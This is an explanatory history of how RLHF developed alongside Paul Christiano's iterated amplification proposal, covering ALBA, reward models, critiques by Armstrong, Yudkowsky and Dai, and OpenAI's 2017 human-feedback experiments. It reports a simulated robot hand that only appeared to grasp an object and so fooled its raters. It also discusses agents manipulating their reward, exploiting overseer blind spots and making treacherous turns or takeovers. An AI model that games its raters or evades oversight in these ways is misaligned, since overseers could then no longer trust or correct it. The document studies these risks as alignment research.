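# How reinforcement learning from human feedback separated from the iterated amplification program

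## What human feedback and iterated amplification are

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its outputs. People compare two outputs and pick the better one, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they pick. Iterated amplification is a proposed way to train models when people can no longer tell which output is better. A person works with copies of the current model as assistants, a new model learns from the answers they produce together, and copies of the new model become the assistants in the next round.

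Paul Christiano worked on both reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and iterated amplification at OpenAI between 2017 and the start of 2021. RLHF became a standard stage in developing commercial AI products. Researchers have tried the full amplification loop only in small or simplified settings.

To illustrate both methods, suppose an engineering firm asks a model for a hundred-page report on the design of a footbridge, and someone has to judge how good the report is.

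### Where a training signal comes from

Training adjusts a model in small steps so that it does better by some measure, called a training signal. The signal can be a correct answer to copy or a score to increase. Textbook machine learning usually takes the signal as given. Christiano and his colleague Dario Amodei pointed out in OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) that in practice it has to come from somewhere, and that a wrong signal can produce unintended and sometimes dangerous behaviour.

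*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), the technical paper behind that announcement, sorts tasks by where the training signal can come from. For some tasks, a program can supply it by checking who won a game of Go or whether a list of numbers is in order. In the bridge report, a program can check that each column of loads adds up and that the total in the summary matches the total in the appendix. This kind of signal is now called a verifiable reward. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) counts the ability to build such rewards from numerical answers, machine-checkable proofs and software tests among the core drivers of recent AI progress.

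Most useful tasks offer nothing so convenient, but a person can often do the task for the model to copy or judge the model's attempt. A passenger can recognize good driving even though no formula defines it, and a person can tell whether the bridge report answers the client's question and is clearly written.

The remaining tasks are beyond what a person can judge. Christiano and his co-authors gave economic policy, the security of a large computer network and the design of a transit system as examples. No single person can do these jobs, or take in enough of the material to judge whether a model has done them well. The results would eventually show how well the model did, but by the co-authors' estimate each new data point on a transit system would take ten years. The soundness of the bridge is similarly hard to judge, and building it and waiting would be a poor way to grade a report.

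A good bridge engineer with a month to spare could judge the report well, so the limit of human judgement depends on time and money as well as skill. But training needs many judgements. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had hired labellers rank the model's answers to about 33,000 prompts. Paying an engineer to spend a month on each prompt would be too expensive.

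When the right training signal is out of reach, researchers usually substitute something easy to measure that correlates with it. Christiano and colleagues worried that this correlation could break down when a model is trained hard on the substitute. For instance, user satisfaction is a fair proxy for long-term benefit to society, but a model trained hard enough on it could learn to raise its ratings by keeping up fraudulent appearances or manipulating users.

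### RLHF in three steps

RLHF deals with tasks that people can judge. Researchers call whoever supplies the judgements the overseer. In the simplest version, the overseer is one person.

1. Collect comparisons. The model produces two outputs for the same task, say two versions of the bridge report, and the overseer marks the better one.
2. Fit a reward model. This is a separate network that learns from the comparisons to predict which output the overseer would prefer. Once it predicts well, it can give a score to any output, including ones the overseer has never seen.
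3. Train the policy. "Policy" is the term for the model under training, seen as a rule for choosing outputs. The policy writes reports, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring reports become more likely.

The overseer can then compare outputs from the improved policy, and the steps can repeat. Accounts of RLHF for language models usually describe the same method but divide the steps a little differently. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, starts with an earlier stage, in which the model learns to follow users' questions, and treats the comparisons and the reward model as a single step.

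The reward model exists to save the overseer's time. Reinforcement learning works by trial and error and can need thousands of hours of practice, far more than a person could rate. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents in video games and simulated robots while a person gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did. One simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 judgements. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), these took one evaluator less than an hour, while the policy got about 70 hours of practice in a simulation running faster than real time. The researchers also spent two hours writing a scoring rule for backflips by hand, which produced a less elegant backflip.

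The evaluator only had to recognise a backflip, not perform or define one. Relying on the evaluator's judgement makes the method attractive, but it can also go wrong, because the reward model learns what the overseer prefers, which may not be what is good. In another experiment, the researchers wanted a robot hand to grasp an object. The policy learned to place the hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it, and the evaluators approved. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture so that evaluators could judge depth.

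### What an unaided rater can check

White lines added to a scene can help a rater judge depth, but no similar visual cue would let a rater judge a hundred-page engineering report. A rater with an hour to compare two versions of the report can check that both cover the topics in the brief and that the drawings match the descriptions, and might trace one or two numbers to their source. They cannot recalculate the forces at every joint, and one bad joint is enough to make the design unsafe.

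This worry is realistic even for professionals. On March 15, 2018, a 174-foot pedestrian span under construction at Florida International University fell onto the road below and killed six people. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street, Miami, Florida*, gave the probable cause as errors in the load and capacity calculations for one connection between the truss and the deck. A second engineering firm had reviewed the design and missed the errors. The trade outlet Construction Dive reported that the demand on the joint was almost double the designers' figure, and that the reviewing firm lacked the budget to evaluate the joints.

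Ordinary raters often make mistakes even on much smaller tasks. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked 475 people recruited online to judge whether single sentences written by a model were accurate. The raters could use the web, and on average they were right 75.1% of the time.

In RLHF, such a rater might compare two versions of the bridge report. One has a crisp, confident summary but contains an error about the joint at the north end. The other is correct but rather plodding. The rater picks the crisp one, and the reward model learns to score reports like it highly. After enough such choices, the policy is very good at writing summaries but has learned nothing about joints.

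### The amplification loop

Christiano and his co-authors had almost this case in mind. Their own example of a question too big for one person was a hundred-page design document together with the question of what the largest risks in implementing it are. Their suggestion was that nobody needs to read the whole document, so long as somebody can split the question up. This is task decomposition. In an appendix they did it for a comparison of two transit designs, working down to such matters as correcting current ridership figures for measurement problems. For the bridge it might begin like this:

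- Is this design safe to build?
  - Can every joint carry its load?
    - How much force reaches the joint at the north end?
    - How much force can that joint resist?
    - Is the margin as large as the building code requires?
  - Will the structure stand at every stage of construction?
  - Which claims about the soil come from test drilling, and which are guesses?

In amplification, the person hands each small question to a separate copy of the current model, reads the answers, asks follow-up questions and then judges the whole. Together, the person and the copies are a slower but stronger overseer than the person alone. A rater with this help does not have to search a hundred pages for the bad joint, because one copy has worked only on that joint. The rater can compare the two numbers for the joint and turn to the pages they came from.

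A team like this is too slow and expensive to consult for every question, so the next step, called distillation, is to train a new model to directly give the answers that the person and the copies reached together. The new model then takes over as the assistant, and the cycle repeats.

At first the model answers at random, so it can't help the person. The person can still answer the smallest questions alone, such as what load page 41 gives for a certain beam, and the model learns to copy those answers. With the model's help, the person can then work out whether a given joint is strong enough. The next model learns to answer that question directly, and the person moves on to the whole span. In each round, the person breaks questions down by only one level. Christiano and colleagues wrote that, if all goes well, the final model approximates what an exponentially large team of copies of the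 person would have said.

The loop resembles the training of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which used a slow search to find better moves than its network could find alone, then trained the network to pick those moves directly. But amplification has no external measure of success like the rules that determine who wins a game of Go. Its only standard is implicit in how the person splits questions and weighs the answers. Some of that weighing depends on values, such as how much traffic disruption to accept for a cheaper bridge, which is why the plan keeps a human involved.

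The splitting can be clumsy and wasteful, because ten copies that do even 10% better than one copy still give the next model something to learn from. The plan also assumes, as OpenAI stated openly, that a person can see what smaller pieces a task is made of and can do the smallest pieces. The second assumption seems safe enough in the bridge example, since an engineer can work out one joint. The first is less certain, because splitting catches a bad joint only if somebody thinks to ask about it, and some flaws lie in how sound parts affect one another. OpenAI's breakdown of network security did include a piece on how attacks on servers and attacks on routers might interact, but a person has to know to include it. The 2018 experiments could not settle whether people can split tasks this way, because they used five toy puzzles and a hand-written program in place of the person.

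Help doesn't automatically make a rater better, either. The assistant that Jain and colleagues built takes an approach similar to the bridge example. It breaks a sentence into its factual claims, searches the web for evidence on each and picks out quotations. When it also showed raters its verdict and confidence, they relied on it too much. Showing only the search results and evidence worked better for sentences where the assistant's confidence was low.

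### How the two fit together

RLHF trains a model from an overseer's judgements without trying to improve the overseer. Amplification was a proposal for making the overseer better. In the 2018 experiments, the new model simply copied the amplified overseer's answers, but Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would instead involve learning a reward function from the amplified overseer and training the model to maximise it. That is RLHF with the amplified overseer making the comparisons. The rater who chooses between the two bridge reports would now have a dozen assistants, but the reward model and the policy would be trained as before.

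Amplification needs some method of training a model on slow, expensive judgements, and RLHF is one such method. But RLHF can be used without amplification, since a company can hire raters, give them no AI assistants, and still get a model that people like.

Amplification is one approach to scalable oversight, the problem of giving accurate training signals on tasks that are too hard or too long for people to judge directly. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) defines the problem in terms of resources, because a limited overseer has to evaluate and steer a more capable system while using far fewer of them. It discusses three related proposals that date from the same year: amplification; recursive reward modelling, in which models trained with human feedback help people judge the next model; and debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge. Some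 researchers, including Jain and colleagues, prefer the term "amplified oversight" because "scalable" can also mean only that a method handles many outputs.

Lambert credits RLHF with enabling the success of ChatGPT, and describes it as now one part of a longer sequence of training stages. The oversight proposals had no comparable success. In *What just happened?*, a critical history of the period, a former OpenAI researcher writes that whatever merits they had were "immediately decoupled" from the engineering work on RLHF. Christiano does not consider the underlying problem solved. In the interview *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports his view that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than they are.

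RLHF succeeded without the amplified overseer its inventors had planned to add. This may mean that amplification was never necessary, or only that most of what customers wanted was work an unaided person could judge, not work like bridge design.

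## 2015 to 2017: human feedback as one part of the amplification plan

Christiano first wrote about training AI on people's evaluations in 2015, two years before OpenAI trained a simulated robot to do a backflip. By his own later account, he already thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI, or get it to do what the people it works for want, was to train it to take actions that people rated highly. People would rate each action by how much they expected to like its consequences, possibly with help from other AI systems. Some researchers at the time were considering more formal approaches, and hoped to write human values down as a mathematical function or to define precisely what it would mean for a system to accept correction.

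He expected the simple version to have problems. Consequences are hard to evaluate, and a model might behave well until it could do serious damage faster than anyone could respond, which safety researchers call a treacherous turn. He did not know whether these problems would become fatal before or after AI had transformed society. But many of the possible fixes also involved learning from expensive evaluations, so someone needed to get that part working anyway. He wrote this account after ChatGPT's release, and hindsight may have shaped it. But it matches the proposals he published in 2016 and 2017, both of which use human feedback as only one component.

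### ALBA

Christiano published a proposal called ALBA in February 2016. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote a critique whose title also begins *ALBA*, and a reader in the comments boiled the proposal down to a loop:

1. A person, H, trains an agent, A, to choose the actions that get the best immediate feedback from H. A decides no better than H does, only faster.
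2. A, perhaps together with H, becomes part of a slower process, A⁺, that makes better decisions than either. H might use A as an assistant, or copies of A might split a problem among themselves.
3. A⁺ takes over H's job, and the loop starts again.

Nobody had a definition of "better" in step 2. The reader wrote that the most anyone could do was look at the process and judge that it ought to make better decisions. The word "immediate" in step 1 means that A tries to maximise only the next piece of feedback, not the total over its lifetime, so any concern for the long run has to come from the overseer's judgement of each action.

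Christiano also wrote code for ALBA and kept a public list of its defects. When he added a scheme to make it more reliable, he moved one entry from the column of things that would fail to the column of things that only needed improvement. *ALBA requires incremental design of good long-term memory systems*, an early critique, called the choice of what information a system should store one of the "most magic" parts. It also gave a reason for optimism, which was that the operators only have to make that choice for a weak system at first, and the weak system can then help them make it for a stronger one.

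### The cycle, one half at a time

In March 2017 Christiano described the strategy behind ALBA in more general terms, and wrote that it was much more important than that implementation. He wanted a safe counterpart to model-free reinforcement learning, which trains a system without building a model of the world to plan with. The safe version had to perform about as well as the unsafe one, or competition would push people to use the latter.

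The key word in the plan is "benign", which roughly describes an agent that is not pursuing ends of its own that conflict with those of the people it serves. The term refers to an agent's intentions rather than its competence, so a benign agent could miscalculate the load on a beam but would not deliberately misstate it to get a design approved. Christiano admitted that the concept was still "extremely informal".

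The cycle begins with a person, H, who is a benign but slow overseer. Reward learning turns H's judgements into a reward function for training a fast agent, A. The cycle also needs robustness, which means that A stays benign even on inputs unlike anything in its training, though it may be useless on them. One candidate method for this was adversarial training, in which people or programs search for inputs that make the agent misbehave, and the agent is then trained on those inputs.

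A ends up able to do roughly the tasks that H can do and that the reinforcement learning algorithm can learn. Christiano did not place these abilities on a single scale, since one agent can be better at law and another at geometry. His wording does not quite fit the backflip example, where the evaluator only had to recognise a backflip, so H's abilities have to include what H can judge as well as what H can do.

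RLHF as companies later practised it is roughly this first half of the cycle, with an unaided person as H. It is slightly less than the full half because it includes reward learning but doesn't by itself deliver robustness. Christiano also pointed out that repeating only the first half, using each agent to train the next, produces weaker and weaker agents, because each agent is weaker than the overseer that trained it.

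Amplification produces a more capable overseer by letting the human, H, consult the agent, A. For example, H might have an hour to think and consult A thousands of times. Christiano wrote this combination as Hᴬ. Running Hᴬ takes thousands of times the resources of running A, which is acceptable because Hᴬ is used for supervision. His preferred method of amplification was "meta-execution", which breaks the work into steps so small that each copy of the agent handles only a little of the material. Hᴬ then replaces H as the overseer and trains A⁺, an agent as fast as A but more capable.

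The main difficulty is making the overseer stronger while keeping it benign. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano ruled out the kind of search that Go programs use, because searching for the best way to reach a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment. He suggested that letting an agent think for longer might preserve it if the agent already "wants" to be aligned in some sense, and that the agent might even become more aligned as it became smarter.

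Christiano doubted that anyone would train a string of separate agents, since nobody trained neural networks that way, so he sketched a version with a single agent that learns from its overseer and also serves as the overseer's assistant. This would be more practical, but the agent could learn to manipulate its reward, and the altered reward would then reinforce further manipulation. To prevent that, the human overseer, H, would have to judge some cases without the agent's help or consult an older copy of it.

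### Why every agent should stay benign

Christiano claimed that every agent in the series would be benign, though he had not formalised the claim and was not sure anyone could. He argued by induction. He assumed that H is benign. If the overseer is benign, and reward learning and robustness work, then the agent it trains is benign. If an agent is benign, and amplification works, then the overseer built from it is also benign.

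Even if both steps work, they may only work with high probability, and small errors can grow. To illustrate, suppose that A goes wrong on one call in a million. Each round of amplification makes ten calls, and a single bad call spoils the result. Hᴬ then fails about ten times in a million, and the agent trained to match it does the same. The next overseer makes ten calls to that agent and fails about a hundred times in a million. After five rounds, one answer depends on the equivalent of 100,000 original calls. The chance that at least one has gone wrong is

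1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 9.5%,

or nearly one in ten. A sixth round takes it to 63%. Ten calls is also a modest number beside the thousands that Christiano had in mind. With a thousand calls per round, it would take only two rounds to reach 63%.

Christiano's post acknowledged that the error probability might increase exponentially. He proposed that amplification should keep the failure rate down as well as raise capability, and he called this reliability amplification. In *universality and security amplification* he used himself as the example. He might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn on one day in a million, and the goal is to combine many copies of him into a group that wants this on only one day in a billion.

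The standard way to reduce errors in computing is to run a calculation three times and take the majority answer. If each copy fails independently with a small probability ε, the majority fails with probability about 3ε². In the ten-call illustration, putting every call to a vote gives a failure rate of about 30ε² per round, which is less than ε whenever ε is below one in thirty. Starting from one in a million, the rate now falls to about three in a hundred billion after one round, using three times the computation. Christiano's own scheme was more complicated and used a form of approval voting.

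Voting stops helping when failures aren't rare. If each copy fails on a question 90% of the time, the majority fails about 97% of the time. Christiano treated questions like this as a separate problem, security amplification, which he hoped to solve partly by limiting how much of the material each copy sees, so that each would be hard to corrupt. Eric Langlois challenged this in 2018, when Christiano offered $10,000 in *Prize for probable problems* for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. Langlois compared the copies to the harmless fragments of code that hackers string together into an attack without changing any of them. He argued that even if no copy can be corrupted alone, the right input might make the copies collectively carry out any computation the attacker chooses. Christiano awarded him $3,000.

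### Why the last agent should be good enough

A benign agent that nobody wants to use would not have solved Christiano's problem. He therefore also claimed that the series would eventually match the best that reinforcement learning could produce, on three conditions:

- For every level of capability short of the maximum, some agent below that level has an amplified version above it.
- If A is at least as capable as B, then Hᴬ is at least as capable as Hᴮ.
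- Reward learning produces an agent at least as capable as the weaker of the overseer and the reinforcement learning algorithm, even with the extra training for robustness.

The condition about crossing every level rules out agents that keep improving but never pass some limit. Suppose capability were a single number, and each round closed half of the remaining distance to 100. The agents would score 50, 75, 87.5 and so on, improving forever without passing 100, even if reinforcement learning could in principle reach 200.

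The conditions rule out such a ceiling. If amplification can cross every level, then some agent below 100, say one at 96, has an amplified version that scores above 100. The series eventually passes 96. Amplifying the first agent past that level must do at least as well as amplifying the agent at 96, so the new overseer also scores above 100, and reinforcement learning can train an agent that does too. Neither 100 nor any other number below the limit of reinforcement learning itself can therefore be a ceiling. Christiano conceded that this argument relied on a "leaky abstraction" of capability. It depends mostly on the first condition, which amounts to saying that people never run out of useful ways to combine the help they have.

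### What it would cost

The safe version also had to be affordable. Christiano's example of an acceptable overhead was

10% + 0.01% × 1000 = 20%.

The 10% is the extra training that reward learning and robustness require. The 0.01% means that training calls the overseer once for every 10,000 runs of the agent, and the 1000 means that each call takes as much computation as 1,000 runs of the agent. Overseeing therefore adds another 10%.

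Christiano's calculation is very sensitive to how often training requires human feedback. The agents in OpenAI's 2017 experiments needed feedback on less than 1% of what they did. At a rate of 1%, his calculation gives an overhead of 1,010%, so the safe system would cost about eleven times as much to train as the unsafe one. In 2018 he wrote that even a tenfold slowdown would leave a plan like his almost totally doomed.

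Training ten agents in sequence takes ten times as long as training one if they all need the same amount of time. If each agent takes only 20% as long as its successor, the total is 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 and so on, or 1.25 times the training time of the final agent alone. Christiano hoped for algorithms whose overhead would shrink towards zero as the underlying methods improved.

### Cotra's conditions and Christiano's odds

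In 2018 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, summarized the plan under the name iterated distillation and amplification. She presented it as a way out of a trade-off. An AI rewarded for the eventual results of its actions can discover strategies no human would think of, but it will be pursuing an imperfect measure of what people want. An AI trained to imitate people, or to take individual steps they find reasonable, is safer but stays near human ability. The plan uses only the safer kind of training and gets the extra ability from amplification. In Cotra's example, someone training an AI personal assistant has one copy of it schedule the client's meetings while another orders lunch and another balances the budget. With this help, the person can make better decisions than they could alone.

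Cotra listed three conditions that seemed necessary for the scheme to be both aligned and highly capable, though probably not sufficient:

- Distillation has to preserve alignment robustly. The fast agent must behave as its overseer would have, without picking up harmful aims or losing anything important that the overseer values.
- Amplification also has to preserve alignment robustly, so that an aligned agent, called many times, doesn't add up to something harmful.
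- At least some human experts must be able to use amplification to reach arbitrarily high levels of ability. There would have to be a threshold of general competence above which a person, with unlimited time, memory and similarly capable assistants, can eventually solve any problem that any intelligence could solve.

The last condition is a remarkable assumption about people, and a company that only wants a model its customers like doesn't need it. RLHF needs something like the condition on distillation but doesn't depend on the other two.

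In his March 2017 post, Christiano gave his basic strategy "a very good chance, perhaps as high as 50%" of eventually producing benign, state-of-the-art agents through model-free reinforcement learning. His largest technical doubt was whether anyone could achieve enough robustness to rule out malign behaviour in general. He also limited the claim to the parts of an AI system that learn end to end. Systems that plan extensively with a model of the world would need separate work, and he expected them to be a sticking point.

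Jessica Taylor, who had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought the arguments for ALBA were hard to act on. In *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda* (2017), she wrote that it was plausible that amplification works and that an overseer can understand what its agent is doing, but that these judgements did not come with a model strong enough to prove anything. She also noted that the plan covers only abilities that a system learns from feedback. This includes recognising objects, for which feedback is available, but not philosophy, because the person giving the feedback needs some way of reasoning that the feedback doesn't explain. Christiano replied that learning was the dominant part of powerful AI and the most urgent to make safe. He expected to change the plan many more times, but did not expect the arguments for it to remain as weak as they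 were.

### Does "aligned" survive more power?

Armstrong objected to the induction itself. In *ALBA* he imagined a reward that tracks human happiness perfectly in ordinary circumstances and in the few unusual ones that people had thought to test. Each overseer passes this reward unchanged to a more powerful agent. Eventually an agent is powerful enough to take over, pushes the world into circumstances nobody had considered, and maximises the reward there, with disastrous results. The reward was safe only when a weak agent pursued it, so Armstrong did not think it made sense to call an agent "aligned" without saying how capable it was.

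Christiano answered that he called an agent "aligned" if it did its best to do what people want, whatever the input. By that definition, an overseer that gives its successor a reward plainly at odds with human interests, when it could have left people in control, was already unaligned. An overseer might still fail out of ignorance or because its training generalised badly, but he counted bad generalisation as the robustness problem, which he thought could be worked on separately. The reader who had summarised ALBA as a loop added that its agents seek only immediate feedback, so they should be incompetent rather than dangerous where the overseer's judgement fails.

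Armstrong was not persuaded. After a further discussion with Christiano in 2018, he agreed that the induction works if "aligned" includes judging one's successor in a way that preserves alignment, including the successor's own ability to preserve alignment, and so on up the chain. But the person at the bottom of the chain would then have to instil all of that in the first agent, and Armstrong found it much less intuitive that anyone could. A commenter also pointed out that smaller steps make it easier for each agent to assess the next, but require more of them. If each step has a 99.9% chance of preserving alignment, the chance for the whole chain falls to about 50% after 700 steps.

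### Yudkowsky's challenge

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote the most detailed critique in March 2018, and Christiano answered it point by point. Yudkowsky argued that aligned parts do not add up to an aligned whole. He borrowed the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which someone who knows no Chinese produces Chinese sentences by following rules. That person can't use the room to order the dinner they want, because they don't know what the sentences mean. Similarly, if thousands of well-meaning agents each handle a fragment of a problem without understanding the whole, their good intentions can't affect the result.

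His test case was a set of agents that each run for a single day, start out knowing arithmetic and can pick up algebra by evening. The question was how they could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that requires a real understanding of calculus. They might blindly operate a larger mind that understood calculus, but then none of them could tell whether that mind was using its knowledge for good or ill.

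Christiano agreed that aligned parts can carry out harmful optimisation, but he thought misalignment came from specific optimisation pressures. He planned to build weak agents without harmful pressures, combine them without introducing any, and repeat the process. He attributed his remaining disagreement with Yudkowsky to how far people can break up intellectual work, and proposed to settle it with experiments on simple tasks where their intuitions differed. Breaking up the work was also only worthwhile if people reach good answers when given enough time. Christiano conceded that amplification could do no better than letting a person think for as long as they liked, but he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually.

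Yudkowsky was much more interested in exact imitation. Suppose someone trains an AI to write a program that solves Rubik's cubes. It is easy to check that the program solves cubes, but far harder to check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send out mobile phone signals. An exact copy of a trustworthy programmer would not add hidden behavior like this. But exact imitation is hard. Yudkowsky noted that it would be easier to build a program that beats the nineteenth-century Go master Shusaku than one that imitates his play well enough to fool a scholar. An AI that could copy people perfectly would already be extremely powerful, and somebody would have to align it first.

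Christiano agreed with nearly all of this, so he did not rely on perfect imitation. He planned to use an overseer that was smarter than the agent and could see enough of its reasoning to notice a hidden purpose, along with methods for preventing rare catastrophic failures. Christiano wrote that if Yudkowsky could convince him that either part was impossible, he would be largely convinced that he was doomed.

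### Imitation or approval

An agent trained on an amplified overseer can learn to give either the answer the overseer would give or the answer the overseer would rate most highly. Early descriptions often left this choice open. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) treats the two as separate proposals and calls the first imitative amplification. With unlimited data, model size and training time, imitative amplification would approach an endless tree of people consulting one another.

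One reader of Cotra's summary trusted training by imitation but not training for approval. Suppose each new agent imitates one person helped by two copies of the previous agent, and the starting agent is a rock. The first agent then imitates one person, the second a group of three, the third a group of seven, and the tenth a group of 1,023. Such a group might do something foolish, but the agent would still be imitating people, and training an agent to win approval doesn't provide that assurance.

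The reader credited Wei Dai, a cryptographer who wrote often about AI safety, with a similar objection to the inductive step. A benign overseer can still have blind spots. Training for approval searches for whatever scores well, and it may find actions that do so only because they trigger a flaw in the overseer's evaluation. As Dai later explained, the agent need not be plotting anything, so an overseer who inspects its reasoning for hostile intent may find none. The robot hand that hovered in front of the camera and only appeared to grasp the object is a small example.

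RLHF trains for approval, while the 2018 toy experiments on amplification used imitation. Dai and the reader trusted approval training less, but it became widely used, and without the stronger overseer that Christiano was counting on to catch the agent's tricks.

Dai also won $5,000, the largest share of Christiano's prize, for questioning whether a system could learn corrigibility from work cut into small pieces. Corrigibility was Christiano's term for the attitude that amplification was supposed to preserve, which roughly means being helpful to the user and keeping the user in control. Dai compared the problem to translation, where much of a translator's skill does not break down into separate questions. Christiano considered the objection reasonable but not decisive.

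A commenter on *Prize for probable problems* raised another, more strategic worry, that some versions of iterated amplification may seem safe even if nobody works out how to protect the overseer from manipulation. A government trying to win a war, or a country afraid of falling behind economically, might dismiss manipulation as an esoteric problem and deploy the system anyway. A method that was only somewhat safer could then leave the world worse off than an obviously dangerous one.

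## 2017 to 2020: making human feedback work, first in games and then in language

Before 2017, most of the machine learning researchers Christiano talked to thought that training AI on human judgements was too expensive to be practical, and many alignment researchers agreed. By Christiano's later account, their reasons were more boring than worries about treacherous turns or an overseer's blind spots. The obvious reason is cost. Paying someone the US minimum wage of $7.25 an hour to rate only 1,000 of the hours an agent spends practising one video game would cost $7,250.

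The doubt was a bigger problem for amplification than for RLHF, because each judgement from an amplified overseer takes more work to produce than an ordinary rater's. If even ordinary judgements were impractical to train on, there was little point in designing better ones. Christiano also hoped that getting RLHF to work would motivate research on the harder problems.

When Christiano started full-time at OpenAI in 2017, he considered having a program give the feedback instead of a person. That would have shown that an agent can learn from a practical amount of feedback. Amodei, his manager, convinced him that feedback from real people would be more compelling.

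### Earlier work on learning from people

Researchers had been training agents on human feedback for years, for reasons unrelated to amplification. Knox and Stone (2008) proposed TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a framework meant for people who know nothing about how the agent learns. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009), volunteers used positive and negative reinforcement to teach a program to play Tetris in sessions of about 15 minutes. TAMER learned to predict the trainer's reward and chose actions based on that prediction. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that the original version considered only the immediate reward. Christiano designed ALBA's agents the same way in 2016.

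The use of comparisons came from another line of work. *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, published by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli in 2012, described an agent that shows an expert short runs of two policies and asks which is better. OpenAI's raters answered almost the same question in 2017. But the expert in the 2012 experiments was simulated, and the method relied on hand-coded features of the task. Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag published a similar approach the same year, in which people compared whole runs instead of short clips. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that their 2017 algorithm followed the same basic approach as Akrour's.

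In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) trace the ancestry much further back, to a 1662 logic textbook that advised readers to weigh goods and evils by their probability, and then forward through Jeremy Bentham to twentieth-century control theory. They see this inheritance as a problem because control engineers usually had goals with a definite best answer, such as using the least energy, while a model of human preferences has none. The problem mattered more once OpenAI moved from robots to writing.

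The 2017 paper's contribution was mostly scale. Akrour's continuous tasks had four degrees of freedom, whereas OpenAI's simulated robots had dozens, and its Atari agents had no hand-coded features. TAMER had also worked in much simpler settings, where an agent can learn the desired behaviour fairly quickly. *Deep TAMER*, which extended it to more complex settings, came out later in 2017.

### Learning a reward from pairs of clips

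The raters in most of the 2017 experiments were contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task. They watched two clips of the agent, one to two seconds each, and picked the better one, usually within three to five seconds. They could also call it a tie. If they said they couldn't compare the two, the researchers discarded the pair.

Christiano and colleagues asked people for comparisons instead of scores because people's comparisons were more consistent. They showed clips instead of single frames because one frame gave raters too little information. Raters needed time just to understand what was happening in a clip, so the researchers looked for the shortest length that made this effort worthwhile.

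The reward model then had to turn these choices into numbers. It gives every moment of a clip a score, and the scores add up to a total for the clip. If R(A) and R(B) are the totals for clips A and B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))).

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. Only the difference matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. In chess, the gap between two players' ratings similarly predicts how often the stronger one wins.

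The lower the probability the reward model gave to the clip the person picked, the larger its penalty in training. This penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the person picks A in the example, the loss is −log(0.73), or about 0.31. If the person picks B, the loss is −log(0.27), or about 1.31, and training will raise B's score and lower A's. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, with a loss of about 0.81. Training adjusts the network's scores to minimise the sum of these losses over all comparisons.

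People sometimes press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious. If A scores 10 points higher than B and a rater picks B by mistake, the plain formula gives a loss of 10, so one mistake could badly distort the scores. The researchers therefore assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time. The predicted probability of choosing B then never falls below 5%, and the same mistake produces a loss of about 3.

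They also trained a small group of reward models, usually three, on different random samples of the comparisons and averaged their scores. The algorithm sent the rater the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differed most. Choosing pairs this way didn't reliably help, and in some tasks choosing them at random worked better.

The policy practised, people compared its latest clips and the reward model learned from their answers, all at the same time.

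The researchers also had to remove signals in the environment that revealed the goal. Many simulations end an attempt when the robot falls over, so the agent can learn that falling is bad without any human feedback. Removing these signals meant that the agent could learn what people wanted only from their feedback.

### What a few hours of feedback bought

The first experiments used tasks that already had a scoring rule, which the researchers hid from the agent and used afterwards to measure its performance. On eight simulated robotics tasks, an agent trained on 700 human comparisons nearly matched one trained on the real score. On one of them, controlling a four-legged robot called Ant, feedback from human raters worked better than feedback from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher score. The researchers had asked the raters to favour clips in which the robot was "standing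 upright", which turned out to be a useful hint.

The seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons the agents learned a good deal in most games, but often less than agents trained on the score. In the racing game Enduro, learning from comparisons worked better than training the standard algorithm on the score, because agents rarely pass another car by exploring at random and raters rewarded any progress towards passing one. In Q*bert the agent trained by people never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.

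Each experiment with human feedback took between 30 minutes and five hours of a person's time. New behaviours, for which no scoring rule existed, took about an hour. Besides the backflip, the researchers used 800 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to run on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach an Enduro car to drive level with other cars instead of passing them. They gave this feedback themselves, so these results don't show what untrained raters could teach.

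The best answer to the doubters was the low cost of the experiments. Five hours of human feedback at minimum wage cost about $36, and the computing for an Atari experiment cost about $25. Christiano and colleagues argued that once human feedback cost about as much as computing, there was little to gain from using even less of it.

### Why the rater had to keep watching

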